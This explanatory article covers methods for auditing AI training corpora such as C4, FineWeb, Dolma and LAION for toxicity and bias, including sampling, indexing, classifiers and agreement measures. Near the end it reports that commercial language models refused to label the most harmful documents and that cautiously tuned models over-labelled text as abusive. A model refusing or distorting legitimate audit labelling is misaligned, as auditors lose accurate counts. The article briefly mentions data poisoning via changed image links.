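# Auditing AI training datasets for bias and toxicity: methods, limits and how often it is done

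## What an audit of training data looks for

In a dataset audit, researchers examine an AI model's training data to answer stated questions and document what they find. They ask whether the data contain hateful, sexual or illegal material, and whether some groups of people appear rarely or are portrayed in demeaning ways. Some auditors work for the organisation that built the dataset, while others are outsiders who downloaded a public copy. Most study the pretraining corpus, the very large collection of text or captioned images that developers first train a model on before refining it for use.

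### From web crawl to corpus

Much of this material comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied pages from the public web since 2007 and lets anyone download the copies. It releases a new crawl almost every month as a snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot from 7 to 20 August with 2.14 billion pages, and 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Common Crawl reports that the November crawl contained 2.2 billion pages and 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes) of uncompressed content.

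Raw web crawl data is poor training material because much of it is menus, duplicates and gibberish. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear account of how the company Hugging Face cleaned its FineWeb corpus. The team started with 96 crawl snapshots and extracted the readable text from each page's code. They removed adult sites with a blocklist, a list of words or web addresses used to mark documents for removal. They then kept the pages that a language classifier scored as English and removed broken or repetitive text. This left about 36 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot cut the total to 20 trillion, and further rules about punctuation, short lines and repeated lines cut it to 15 trillion.

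C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is older and much smaller. Google researchers built it from a single snapshot, taken in April 2019, and discarded every document that contained any word from a blocklist of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4's English version holds 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens.

Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes web pages with code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, books and Wikipedia. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe cutting about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11, which left about 3 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. They ran a toxicity classifier on the web pages and deleted every sentence that scored above a chosen threshold. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published both a pool of 9 trillion tokens for the institute's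 later corpus, Dolma 3, and the mix of about 6 trillion that they prepared for training. An auditor has to say which of the two they are examining, since a mix can repeat some documents and leave others out.

Image datasets come from the same crawls. LAION-400M, a test case in *SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023), consists of over 400 million images from Common Crawl, each with its accompanying text. DataComp is a later, larger collection of the same type.

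These corpora are too large for anyone to read. Dolma has 2.3 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, about 17,500 years. Processing a whole corpus by machine also takes a lot of computation. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 H100 GPU hours to run one small classifier over FineWeb. Auditors therefore work from samples and automatic counts, and most disputes in this field are about whether those counts mean what they appear to mean.

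### Toxicity and three kinds of bias

Toxicity is an umbrella label for rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit content. Soldaini and colleagues concede that it has no single definition, and in practice what counts as toxic depends on the tool used to measure it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran Common Crawl sentences through four filters of the kind developers apply before training and three guardrails, which are models that screen a chatbot's prompts and answers. All four filters let through a sentence advertising webcam sex shows, but all three guardrails rated it unsafe.

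Representation bias means that groups appear much more or much less often than they do in a stated reference population. Dodge and colleagues used the location of a web page's server as a rough proxy for its author's country, and found that 51.3% of the C4 pages they sampled were hosted in the United States. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Many sites rent servers abroad, but that probably does not fully explain a gap of nearly thirty to one.

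Auditors need to examine the reference population as closely as the count. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, searched samples of Common Crawl for named people and found an average of 85,276 mentions of Western men per sample and 22,185 of Western women. They could recognise only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database that lists more men than women, so the ratio partly reflects the database.

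Association bias means that a group appears with certain words, themes or sentiments more often than the overall frequency of each would predict. Díaz and colleagues searched C4 for terms related to old age and found that "dementia" and "degeneration" were among the words most strongly associated with them. The typical topics were medical conditions, assisted living and skin care.

Label bias is bias in the tags that people or software attach to the data, and it can affect even harmless text. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) examines RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings scored by Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service. Perspective often marked neutral or factual statements about demographic groups as attacks on identity. A new filter trained on those scores would repeat the same mistake.

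A dataset can score low for toxicity and still be biased. C4's makers removed every document that contained a word on their blocklist, but the remaining text was still skewed towards American servers and still linked age with dementia. FineWeb's makers filtered out adult sites, but the most skewed association they found afterwards was between words for religion and words for intimacy, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". Filtering can also add to the bias. When Stranisci and Hardmeier applied C4's blocklist to their samples, it removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men.

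Text can also be toxic without showing association bias, as in a forum whose members insult every group equally often. A slur is not always hostile, either. In a study by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, automatic filters flagged a sentence that admiringly describes a fictional character with a word many lesbians have reclaimed, but the human annotators would have kept it. They would have kept 88.5% of everything the filters flagged. There were only two annotators, both students, and the researchers chose the 500 sentences partly because the systems disagreed about them, so the figure does not estimate the rate for the web at large. It is still a strong reason not to treat a flag as a finding of harm. Word lists also miss some hateful text because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, people can express hatred through innuendo without using any listed word.

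### Auditing the data and testing the model

In a dataset audit, researchers examine the training data itself, whereas in a model test they give the trained model prompts or questions and study its answers. Dodge and colleagues did both, and their results illustrate what each method can find.

To test a model for bias, researchers put 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering system built on a model pretrained on the C4 corpus. Each question forced a choice between people of two ethnicities. For example, one said that an Arab woman and a Jewish woman attend a class together, then asked who was a bad driver. The answers favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab". The researchers then counted the positive and negative words that shared a paragraph with either term in C4. Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish", compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

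The two results agree in direction, but Dodge and colleagues note that they have not shown that one caused the other. Showing that would require changing the data, retraining the model and comparing the results. The corpus count did show that the gap varied by source. The gap of 7.5 percentage points shrank to 4.5 in articles from the *New York Times* and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera. Testing the finished model could not have revealed this, nor can it show which documents a filter removed before training.

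Auditors cannot determine a model's behaviour from its training data alone. Díaz and colleagues cite the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues that design choices such as compression techniques, privacy guarantees and even the learning rate can contribute to a model's biases. Developers also train models further on other data after pretraining. A dataset audit misses these influences, and testing the model measures the combined result without separating the causes.

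Researchers sometimes audit the training data first and then test the models trained on it. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of whether small models can stand in for larger ones in research on bias, first compared two corpora for mentions of gender and religion and for toxic and hateful sentences. The small-model corpus covered similar topics to the other and had more toxic sentences. This showed that the data contained material from which models could learn bias, but the researchers still had to test the models to find out whether they had learned it.

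### Five measures from one table

Suppose that an auditor draws 1,000 documents, runs a toxicity classifier over them, and also has a person read every one. Take the person's verdict as the truth for now. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Person: toxic | Person: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Classifier does not flag | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

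**Prevalence** is the true share of documents that have the property an audit is looking for. If 50 of 1,000 documents have it, the prevalence is 5%. If a classifier flags 10% of those documents, an auditor who publishes the raw flag rate will report twice the true prevalence.

**Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are truly toxic (40 of 100, or 40%). **Recall** is the share of toxic documents that the classifier flagged (40 of 50, or 80%). **Specificity** is the share of harmless documents that it did not flag (890 of 950, or about 94%).

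Precision is the measure most likely to mislead, because it depends on prevalence. In a cleaner corpus where only 5 documents in 1,000 are toxic, the same classifier, with the same recall and specificity, will catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 63 others, so its precision falls to 6%.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two raters agree after an allowance for chance. Auditors mostly use it for pairs of human annotators, but the classifier and the person in the table will do. They agree on 40 + 890 documents, an observed agreement of 0.93. Had each handed out the same number of verdicts at random, both would have said "toxic" with probability 0.10 × 0.05 and "harmless" with probability 0.90 × 0.95, which makes 0.86 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

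κ = (0.93 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.50

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters most when one verdict is rare. If a reader flags 5% of documents, a classifier that never flags anything agrees with the reader on 95% of them but has a kappa of 0. The two students who judged sentences for Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues agreed 85% of the time, and their kappa was 0.46.

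### Where the practice came from

Researchers asked for better records of datasets before anyone audited a web-scale corpus. Two proposals in 2018, for "data statements" and "datasheets", asked dataset makers to record how they had collected the data, what it contained and what it was for. Most makers of web corpora did not do this, and in 2020 and 2021 other people began to examine and document the corpora themselves. Dodge and colleagues, who studied C4, list several of these early efforts. One team measured toxicity and unreliable news in OpenWebText, a corpus of pages linked from Reddit. Another found hate speech and adult content in Common Crawl. A third recruited 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, to check whether multilingual corpora contained the languages on their labels. Researchers also audited image datasets, and Díaz and colleagues report that audits led to the withdrawal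 of two, MegaFace and Tiny Images.

Based on their own work, Dodge and colleagues called for documentation of where the text came from, what it contains, and what the filters removed. Later auditors have largely adopted this standard, but developers have been less receptive. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that the reports briefly became more open about filtering after 2021, then described it only in general terms.

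### The order of work

An audit begins with a question specific enough to answer at least roughly, such as "What share of C4's documents insult a religious group?" "Is C4 toxic?" is too vague. The auditor then draws a sample from a fixed snapshot of the dataset, using a method that allows the results to be generalized to the whole snapshot.

The auditor next measures the data with a word list, a classifier, human readers or some combination. For pictures of people, the auditor usually records perceived gender or race, a label that a person or a model assigns from appearance and that may not match the depicted person's own identity. Before anyone draws a conclusion, people have to check the method by reading some of what it flagged and some of what it did not. The auditor can then correct the figure for any errors found, compare it with a reference population, and consider what it implies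 for a model.

Audits have to be repeated because new snapshots keep arriving and the classifiers change too. A rise in measured toxicity between two audits might come from the data or the classifier. To tell these apart, auditors can keep an anchor set, a fixed sample that they rescore in every audit. Because its text stays the same, any change in its scores comes from the classifier.

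## Choosing the question, getting the data and drawing a sample

Díaz and colleagues at Google Research wrote the SoUnD framework to help auditors turn a general worry about bias into something they can count. They sort questions by whether they concern who is in the data, what is in the data, or how the two are associated. "Who" questions cover whether people appear at all and which social groups they seem to belong to. "What" questions cover topics, sexual or violent content, and where the pages came from. Questions about association combine people and content, for example how often sexual images accompany captions that mention lesbians.

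Auditors choose what to count based on the harm they are concerned about. They measure how often certain people appear in the data if a model might work badly for them, and look for sexual images if an image generator might produce pornography without being asked. Combining every group with every kind of content would give too many results to use, so Díaz and colleagues advise starting with the most general question and narrowing it down. They suggest beginning with age, gender and race, and how each relates to sensitive content.

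They deliberately give no fixed list of groups. Hispanic surnames are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so auditors cannot separate the two populations by counting surnames, and a list of words about disability written today would differ from one written 30 years ago. Auditors have to choose their own groups and terms and should publish them.

For each analysis, the auditor fills in a short plan. They note whether they will count something directly, such as pronouns, or use a classifier to estimate something, such as a person's age in a photograph. They also note the effort involved and any word lists or classifiers they need. Later, they add the result and the action they took.

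Díaz and colleagues tried this on C4, imagining a product team that wanted to build a new dataset from it. They counted about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. They left out nonbinary pronouns because they had no reliable way to tell a singular "they" from a plural one. A team building a test set might copy sentences and swap the pronouns until the numbers are even. A team with little money might instead document the imbalance and check the finished model for gender bias.

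One paper examined sexual images in LAION-400M that accompany words for queer identities. Anyone training a general-purpose image generator might want to delete these images, but that could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. The paper therefore suggests rebalancing the data after deletion, or tagging sexual content instead of deleting it. The paper's audits were toy examples, and nobody trained a model to see whether the suggested actions worked.

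### Reference population, snapshot and stage of filtering

Pronoun counts are hard to interpret without a reference population. Masculine pronouns make up about 62% of the gendered pronouns counted in C4, and men are about half of the world's people, so by that comparison C4 over-represents them. An auditor who wants to know whether C4's makers caused the imbalance should instead compare C4 with the unfiltered crawl, and might find no difference.

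The auditor also has to decide whether to examine the data before or after filtering. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, started from public corpora such as FineWeb. They removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and filtered toxic text in nine languages (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*). An audit of the public corpora would therefore not describe the data Apertus was trained on. Auditors need the filtered data to find out what reaches the model, and both versions to find out what the filters removed and whom it was about.

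### Levels of access

Anyone can download an open text corpus such as C4 or Dolma, draw a random sample, run a classifier over every document and let others check the results. Other datasets, including LAION-400M and DataComp, contain only captions and the web addresses of images. An auditor can study the captions immediately but has to fetch the images, some of which will no longer be available.

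Some researchers let outsiders search a corpus without downloading it. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that counts how often any string of characters occurs in 46 terabytes of text and retrieves the documents that contain it. An auditor can use it to check whether a particular slur or web page is present, but not to draw a random sample, because every query needs a string. Searching for a common word and picking hits at random would favour long documents, which contain the word more often.

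For most commercial models, only the developer's staff can see the training data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, note that the makers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 revealed little about the sources, size or contents of theirs. Staff can run audits themselves, as Google's researchers did when they analysed how the training data for the earlier PaLM model represented gender, race and religion. Outsiders cannot repeat these audits, even where disclosure laws require the developer to document the data.

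### When a dataset is a list of links

Downloading the images is fairly easy, but links stop working over time. *LAION-400M* (2021), which introduced the dataset, reports that a single machine can fetch 100 million images in 20 hours. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in a copy collected in September 2022, the year after the dataset came out. That copy held 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7% of the original.

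*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure for DataComp. By April 2026 the team had tried 371.8 million of its addresses and downloaded something from 76.1% of them. Servers refused 6.5% of the requests, another 6.4% led to missing pages, and 2.9% failed because the domain name no longer worked. Only 39.6% of the addresses gave a usable image, but most of the drop from 76.1% came from the team's rule against small images.

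Missing images can distort an audit's results if they differ from the rest. For example, if 90.7% of the original images survived and 2% of those are sexual, the true share in the original dataset could be anywhere from 1.8%, if none of the missing images were sexual, to 11.1%, if all of them were. If only 76.1% survived, the range is 1.5% to 25.4%. Neither extreme is likely, but websites probably delete pornographic or illegal images sooner than other images, so auditors should not assume that the losses are random.

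An auditor who replaces each dead link with a live one will end up describing only the pages that survived. It is better to record each failure and report how many there were. Replacement can suit other purposes, such as building a collection of images. In *Theia* (2026), researchers wanted exactly 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a dataset of links to pictures of disasters and accidents, so whenever a download failed permanently, their software took another link from the 1.7 million still available.

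A working link may also lead to a different image from the one the dataset's makers saw. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that this allows data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material that others will train on. Keeping copies of the images, where copyright allows it, solves both problems. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) does this on the understanding that all its images are in the public domain.

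### Random, stratified and targeted samples

In a simple random sample, every document has the same chance of selection, so the share of toxic documents in the sample is a fair estimate of the share in the corpus, provided the auditor has defined what counts as a document. In LAION-2B-en, a set of 2.32 billion English captions, Elazar and colleagues found that 1.25 billion also appeared elsewhere in the set. The caption "Front Cover" occurred about a million times. An auditor studying what a model is trained on should count every copy, but one studying how varied the material is should remove duplicates first.

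In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the corpus into groups, called strata, and samples each separately. This is useful when the property is rare. Take the invented classifier from the previous section, which flagged 10% of documents. Of the flagged documents 40% were toxic, and of the rest about 1.1%. An auditor with time to read 1,000 documents could read 500 of each and weight the results by the size of each stratum:

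0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1.1% ≈ 5%

This matches the true prevalence. Without the weights, the estimate would be about 21%. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.35 for a simple random sample of 1,000. An auditor using simple random sampling would have to read about 2,100 documents to get the same margin of error.

In a targeted sample, the auditor looks for documents that are likely to have the property. Girrbach and colleagues needed examples of people from seven racial and ethnic categories to train a classifier, so they searched LAION-400M's captions for related keywords and took a million images for each category. That gave them enough examples of the rarer groups, but a sample with equal numbers can't be used to estimate how common each group is.

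Sample selection can also affect how well annotators agree. To check their classifier, Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images, stratified by the gender and race the classifier had predicted. The labels for race agreed with a kappa of 0.654, higher than other studies had reported. The researchers attributed this to having selected the images by the classifier's labels. Agreement on a random set of images could well be lower.

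### How many documents to read

For a simple random sample, the number of documents needed depends on the expected prevalence *p* and the margin of error *d* that the auditor will accept. At 95% confidence, the formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a prevalence of 2% to within 0.2 percentage points requires a sample of 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.002², or about 18,800 documents. At a minute each, one person would need about eight working weeks to read them. Halving the margin to 0.1 points would quadruple the sample to about 75,300, while a margin of 1 point would require about 750.

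The size of the corpus barely affects how many documents an auditor needs to sample, which is about 18,800 whether the corpus holds 365 million or 4 billion. But the auditor needs that many documents for each group to be reported on separately. If only 1% of documents mention a group, a simple random sample would have to include 1.88 million documents to contain enough that do. Stratifying by group avoids the need for such a large sample. Detecting a change between two audits takes even larger samples.

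The formula also assumes that the auditor picks documents independently. Taking many pages from each of a few websites is often easier, but pages from one site tend to be alike, so each extra page adds less information. If *m* is the number of pages per site and *ρ* measures how alike those pages are, from 0 to 1, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pages per site and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the required sample rises from 18,800 pages to about 54,500.

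Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare content. Suppose an auditor checks 3 million random pages for some kind of illegal material and finds none. If a share *p* of all pages contained it, the chance of finding none in *n* random pages would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/n, or one in a million here. A corpus of 3 billion pages could therefore still contain about 3,000 pages with the material, even if the auditor's method detects every case in the sample.

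A random sample can miss rare but serious content, as LAION-5B, a later and larger collection of image links, shows. After researchers discovered links to suspected child sexual abuse material in it, its makers removed 2,236 links and released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). A random sample of 3 million pairs from the original would have contained about one of those links on average, with a 30% chance of containing none. The makers found them by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million digital fingerprints of known illegal images and web addresses. A dataset's date and version also matter, because an audit of the original LAION-5B no longer describes what people can download.

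### Searching a whole corpus

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, argue that samples can miss rare clusters of harmful text. They point to a 2021 audit by Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano, which covered 1% of Common Crawl's files, and to *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), which covered a million random pages. Altemir Marinas and colleagues instead index the whole dataset, recording which documents contain each word so that a search does not have to reread all the text.

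One team used the search engine Elasticsearch to index 1.5 terabytes of a filtered version of FineWeb-2 in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. They indexed the German text at 79 gigabytes an hour, finishing in about eight hours. They indexed the French text at 34 gigabytes an hour because they had divided its index into too few parts.

Users can search the index in several ways:

- A match query finds documents that contain any of the words, in any order.
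- A phrase query requires the words in order, with a few others between them if the user allows it.
- An exact-term query finds one word as written, without its plural or other forms.
- A fuzzy query tolerates one or two wrong letters.
- A Boolean query can require several terms at once.

On the German index, fuzzy queries took 3.5 seconds on average and the others less than 0.2.

Searching a dataset this way is useful for finding a known problem but gives a poor estimate of how common it is. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned pages that made the claim and a parenting site's page that rejected it. A search for "transtrenders", a derogatory word for people accused of pretending to be transgender, returned an article asking readers not to use the word and the website of an investment firm called Transtrend. The engine also ranks its results, so the top hits are not typical of the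 rest. A search also misses innuendo, as any word list does.

Comparing languages is harder still. For a later and much larger index, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used a dictionary of slurs and insults with 592 terms for English and 21 for Italian, so a lower Italian count may only reflect the shorter list. They also searched for 17 weapons-related chemicals, including glycerine, which is also a common ingredient in soap. They reported raw counts instead of prevalence because earlier research suggests that what a model memorises depends on how often information occurs, not on its share of the data. Raw counts are sensible for a safety search, but they do not allow a fair comparison between corpora of different sizes.

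They accept that samples are useful for exploration but say that guaranteeing a model's safety requires covering all the training data. Full coverage is unnecessary for common material. A million random pages would estimate a prevalence of 2% to within 0.03 percentage points, and classifier errors would matter far more than sampling error. They are right that a sample is nearly useless for finding a handful of pages on making chemical weapons. But an index only helps if somebody thinks to run the right search, and theirs covered 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus.

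Elazar and colleagues built What's In My Big Data, a tool that combines an Elasticsearch index with a program that scans every document and counts whatever the auditor specifies. They used it on a single large machine to compare ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. Because the program applies the same rule to every document, it can produce totals for a whole corpus. They then corrected these totals by hand-checking a sample. For phone numbers, 94 of the 100 matches they checked in RedPajama were real, but only 7 of 100 in LAION-2B-en.

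Newer tools search faster or take up less space. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced an index of 5 trillion tokens built on a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This places all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, and the engine can count them in RedPajama in less than 20 milliseconds on average. Xu and colleagues put the size of such an index at about six times that of the text, and compressed theirs to 44% of the text's size. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine, and estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days. Both tools find only exact matches, so a misspelt slur must be searched for separately. An Elasticsearch index can handle misspellings but takes up about twice as much space as the text.

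An auditor can use sampling and searching to answer different questions, and can publish both kinds of result. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safety Pretraining* that every new dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card" giving an overall safety score and the frequency of harmful text in each of several categories.

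## Counting toxic text

Auditors count toxic text with a word list, a trained classifier, or a language model given a written definition of toxicity. These methods can produce very different results. Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in 0.01% of C4's documents with a word list and in 5.75% with a classifier. The word list found so little because C4's makers had already filtered the dataset with a similar list.

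### Blocklists

A program can compare each document with a word list and return the matches. Anyone can see why the program flagged a document, and running it is cheap. Elazar and colleagues ran a word list over C4 in about three and a quarter hours on a 224-processor machine, at an estimated cost of $31.

Most errors come from words that also have harmless uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched the same Common Crawl sentences with two word lists. The list C4's makers used mostly caught sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The five most common matches for the other list, from a database of hateful terms called HateBase, included "slave" and "blacks", but also "married to" and "of white".

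Searches for unmistakable insults can also return harmless text. When Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched German web pages for "halt die Fresse", roughly "shut your face", the top results included a mug from a band's online shop.

A program can flag whole sites by checking their addresses against a list, without reading the pages. One widely used list, UT1, marks 3.5 million domains as adult. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of web text in minority languages, uses UT1 to label pages but lets users decide whether to delete them, mainly because the list wrongly includes some sites. UT1 also misses adult sites that nobody has added yet.

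### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. It usually gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Many classifiers learned from the same online comments, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, published with labels for insults, threats and obscenity.

The simplest classifiers, such as fastText, turn each word into a list of numbers, average the numbers over the whole text and apply a short formula to the averages. They mostly ignore word order, but they are fast enough to run on a whole corpus. For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained two on Jigsaw comments, one to detect hate and one to detect sexual or obscene content. When they reproduced C4's filtering steps, their software needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte. At that rate, one large machine would process Dolma's 200 terabytes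 of raw text in about five days.

HateBERT and Detoxify use transformers, neural networks that process each word in the context of the others. HateBERT is a version of Google's BERT model with extra training on abusive language. Detoxify, an open-source package trained on Jigsaw comments, gives separate scores for insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity. Transformers need far more computation than fastText. BERT-style models can handle only 512 tokens at a time, so auditors must cut or split longer pages, or use a long-document model such as Longformer.

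Some classifiers are closed products. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) gives the example of Google SafeSearch, which the developers of the language model Gopher used to filter its training data. Auditors who use Perspective cannot inspect its model either, and Google has changed that model over the years and is now shutting down the service.

Classifiers trained on short comments can easily misclassify web pages, and their results differ. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same sentences. Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check (a simple open-source classifier) flagged 2,155 and a fastText model flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged nearly all of the sentences Perspective flagged, but only 35.8% of those fastText flagged. Profanity-check and fastText therefore flagged largely different sentences, despite their similar totals.

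Developers sometimes check one classifier against another. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a transformer classifier that NVIDIA researchers trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. They judged it by how closely its scores matched Perspective's on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. This measures agreement with Perspective, even where Perspective is wrong.

### Language models with a written definition

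An auditor can instead give a language model each document along with a written definition of toxic text, examples and borderline cases. The model returns a label, sometimes with reasons. It can make distinctions that a word list cannot, such as between promoting suicide and helping people who are considering it.

Cost is the main obstacle to counting toxic text, and developers reduce it by training small models to copy large ones. For *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) wrote an 8,000-word manual for labelling documents on 18 properties, including a five-level rating for unsafe content. They had several large models label a sample by following the manual, then trained small models on those labels. The largest of these small models takes 10.3 hours on one H100 GPU to label a million documents.

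At that rate, C4's 365 million documents would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $7,500, or about 240 times what Elazar and colleagues spent on their classifier. A research group could still afford this, and the price covers all 18 properties.

Language models used to label abusive text can be biased towards labelling too little or too much of it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Zhang (2025) on this problem. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, which had been trained to follow instructions, labelled too little text as abusive. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat, which had also been trained on human feedback to be cautious, labelled too much. These models are old, but the result is a reason to check any new one for bias in either direction.

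Models may also refuse to label the worst documents, and an auditor who drops those documents will undercount the most harmful text. Idahl and colleagues encountered refusals from commercial models and labelled a small number of documents by hand. They also tested their own models against Gemini 3 Pro's labels on 3,000 documents rather than against human labels, and they acknowledge that their models and Gemini could make the same errors.

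### Choices that move the count

Two auditors using the same classifier can report very different figures, partly because they count different units of text. Elazar and colleagues ran their classifier on each sentence and called a document toxic if any sentence was. Under this rule, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless sentences, independently of each other, will flag 2% of harmless documents with 10 sentences and 33% of those with 200.

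Longer documents also have more chances to contain a listed word. Elazar and colleagues' results for three corpora show how much this matters:

| Corpus | Median length in tokens | Documents with an offensive term | Offensive terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (image captions) | 10 | 0.89% | 946 |
| OSCAR (web pages) | 423 | 8.97% | 514 |
| peS2o (academic papers) | 4,582 | 17.0% | 136 |

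The academic papers look like the most toxic of the three corpora by share of documents, and the captions the least, but measuring by share of words reverses the order. Neither measure is wrong, so an auditor comparing corpora with documents of different lengths should report both.

Auditors who split long pages also have to combine the scores of the pieces. Mendu and colleagues, in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, split pages into 500-character pieces, scored each with Perspective, and used the highest score. If a page has 20 pieces, one scoring 0.9 and the rest 0.05, its maximum is 0.9 but its mean is about 0.09, so at their threshold of 0.4 the page counts as toxic only if the maximum is used. Taking the maximum catches a single toxic paragraph in a long page, but it also flags the page if just one piece is wrongly scored as toxic.

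Thresholds vary widely, even for the same classifier. For Perspective, Mendu and colleagues used 0.4 and Stranisci and Hardmeier used 0.8, while *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports filtering training data at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. When Soldaini and colleagues tried two extreme thresholds for Dolma's classifiers, 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. They chose 0.4 to keep enough text for training, which is a sensible reason for a developer but doesn't establish that about 6% of the text is toxic.

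Auditors also have to decide whether text that discusses a harm counts as toxic. A news report about a racist attack may quote the attacker, and a page on suicide prevention has to mention suicide. A classifier that labels text only as safe or toxic has no category for these cases.

### Three million pages from three corpora

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft labelled pages as safe, topical or toxic. Topical pages discuss a harm neutrally, while toxic pages promote it or help people carry it out. For example, a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. They applied the labels to five kinds of harm, including ideological harm, which covers misinformation, conspiracy theories and political radicalisation.

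To test their methods, the researchers needed pages labelled by people. They took a million random pages from Common Crawl and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to pick out those even remotely related to the five harms, which left about 50,000. From these they selected examples of every topic, then added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts labelled each page independently, with an agreement of 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

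The team then wrote a longer prompt containing definitions and worked examples, and refined it repeatedly to improve its results on the labelled pages. This probably makes the prompt's scores look somewhat better than they would on fresh pages. They compared it with Perspective, and also ran the same prompt on other language models:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on GPT-4 Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 |
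| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Prompt on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Prompt on Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Prompt on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Perspective missed about half of the toxic pages, partly because its makers designed it to detect abusive language, not misinformation or drug dealing. It is more worrying that the prompt worked much less well on other models. R1 found 3% of the toxic pages with the same prompt. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the prompt on GPT-4 Omni. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may well follow the prompt better, but an auditor who changes the model needs to test the prompt again.

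The prompt did best on sexual content, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. On hate and violence, precision fell to 0.73 and recall to 0.61, mainly because of pages that report a hateful act without endorsing it. Precision on self-harm was 0.59, but this is very uncertain because the set contained only 12 toxic self-harm pages.

Mendu and colleagues then used the prompt to label 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. These are the shares it labelled toxic:

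| Harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| **Any toxic content** | **4.1%** | **2.1%** | **3.9%** |

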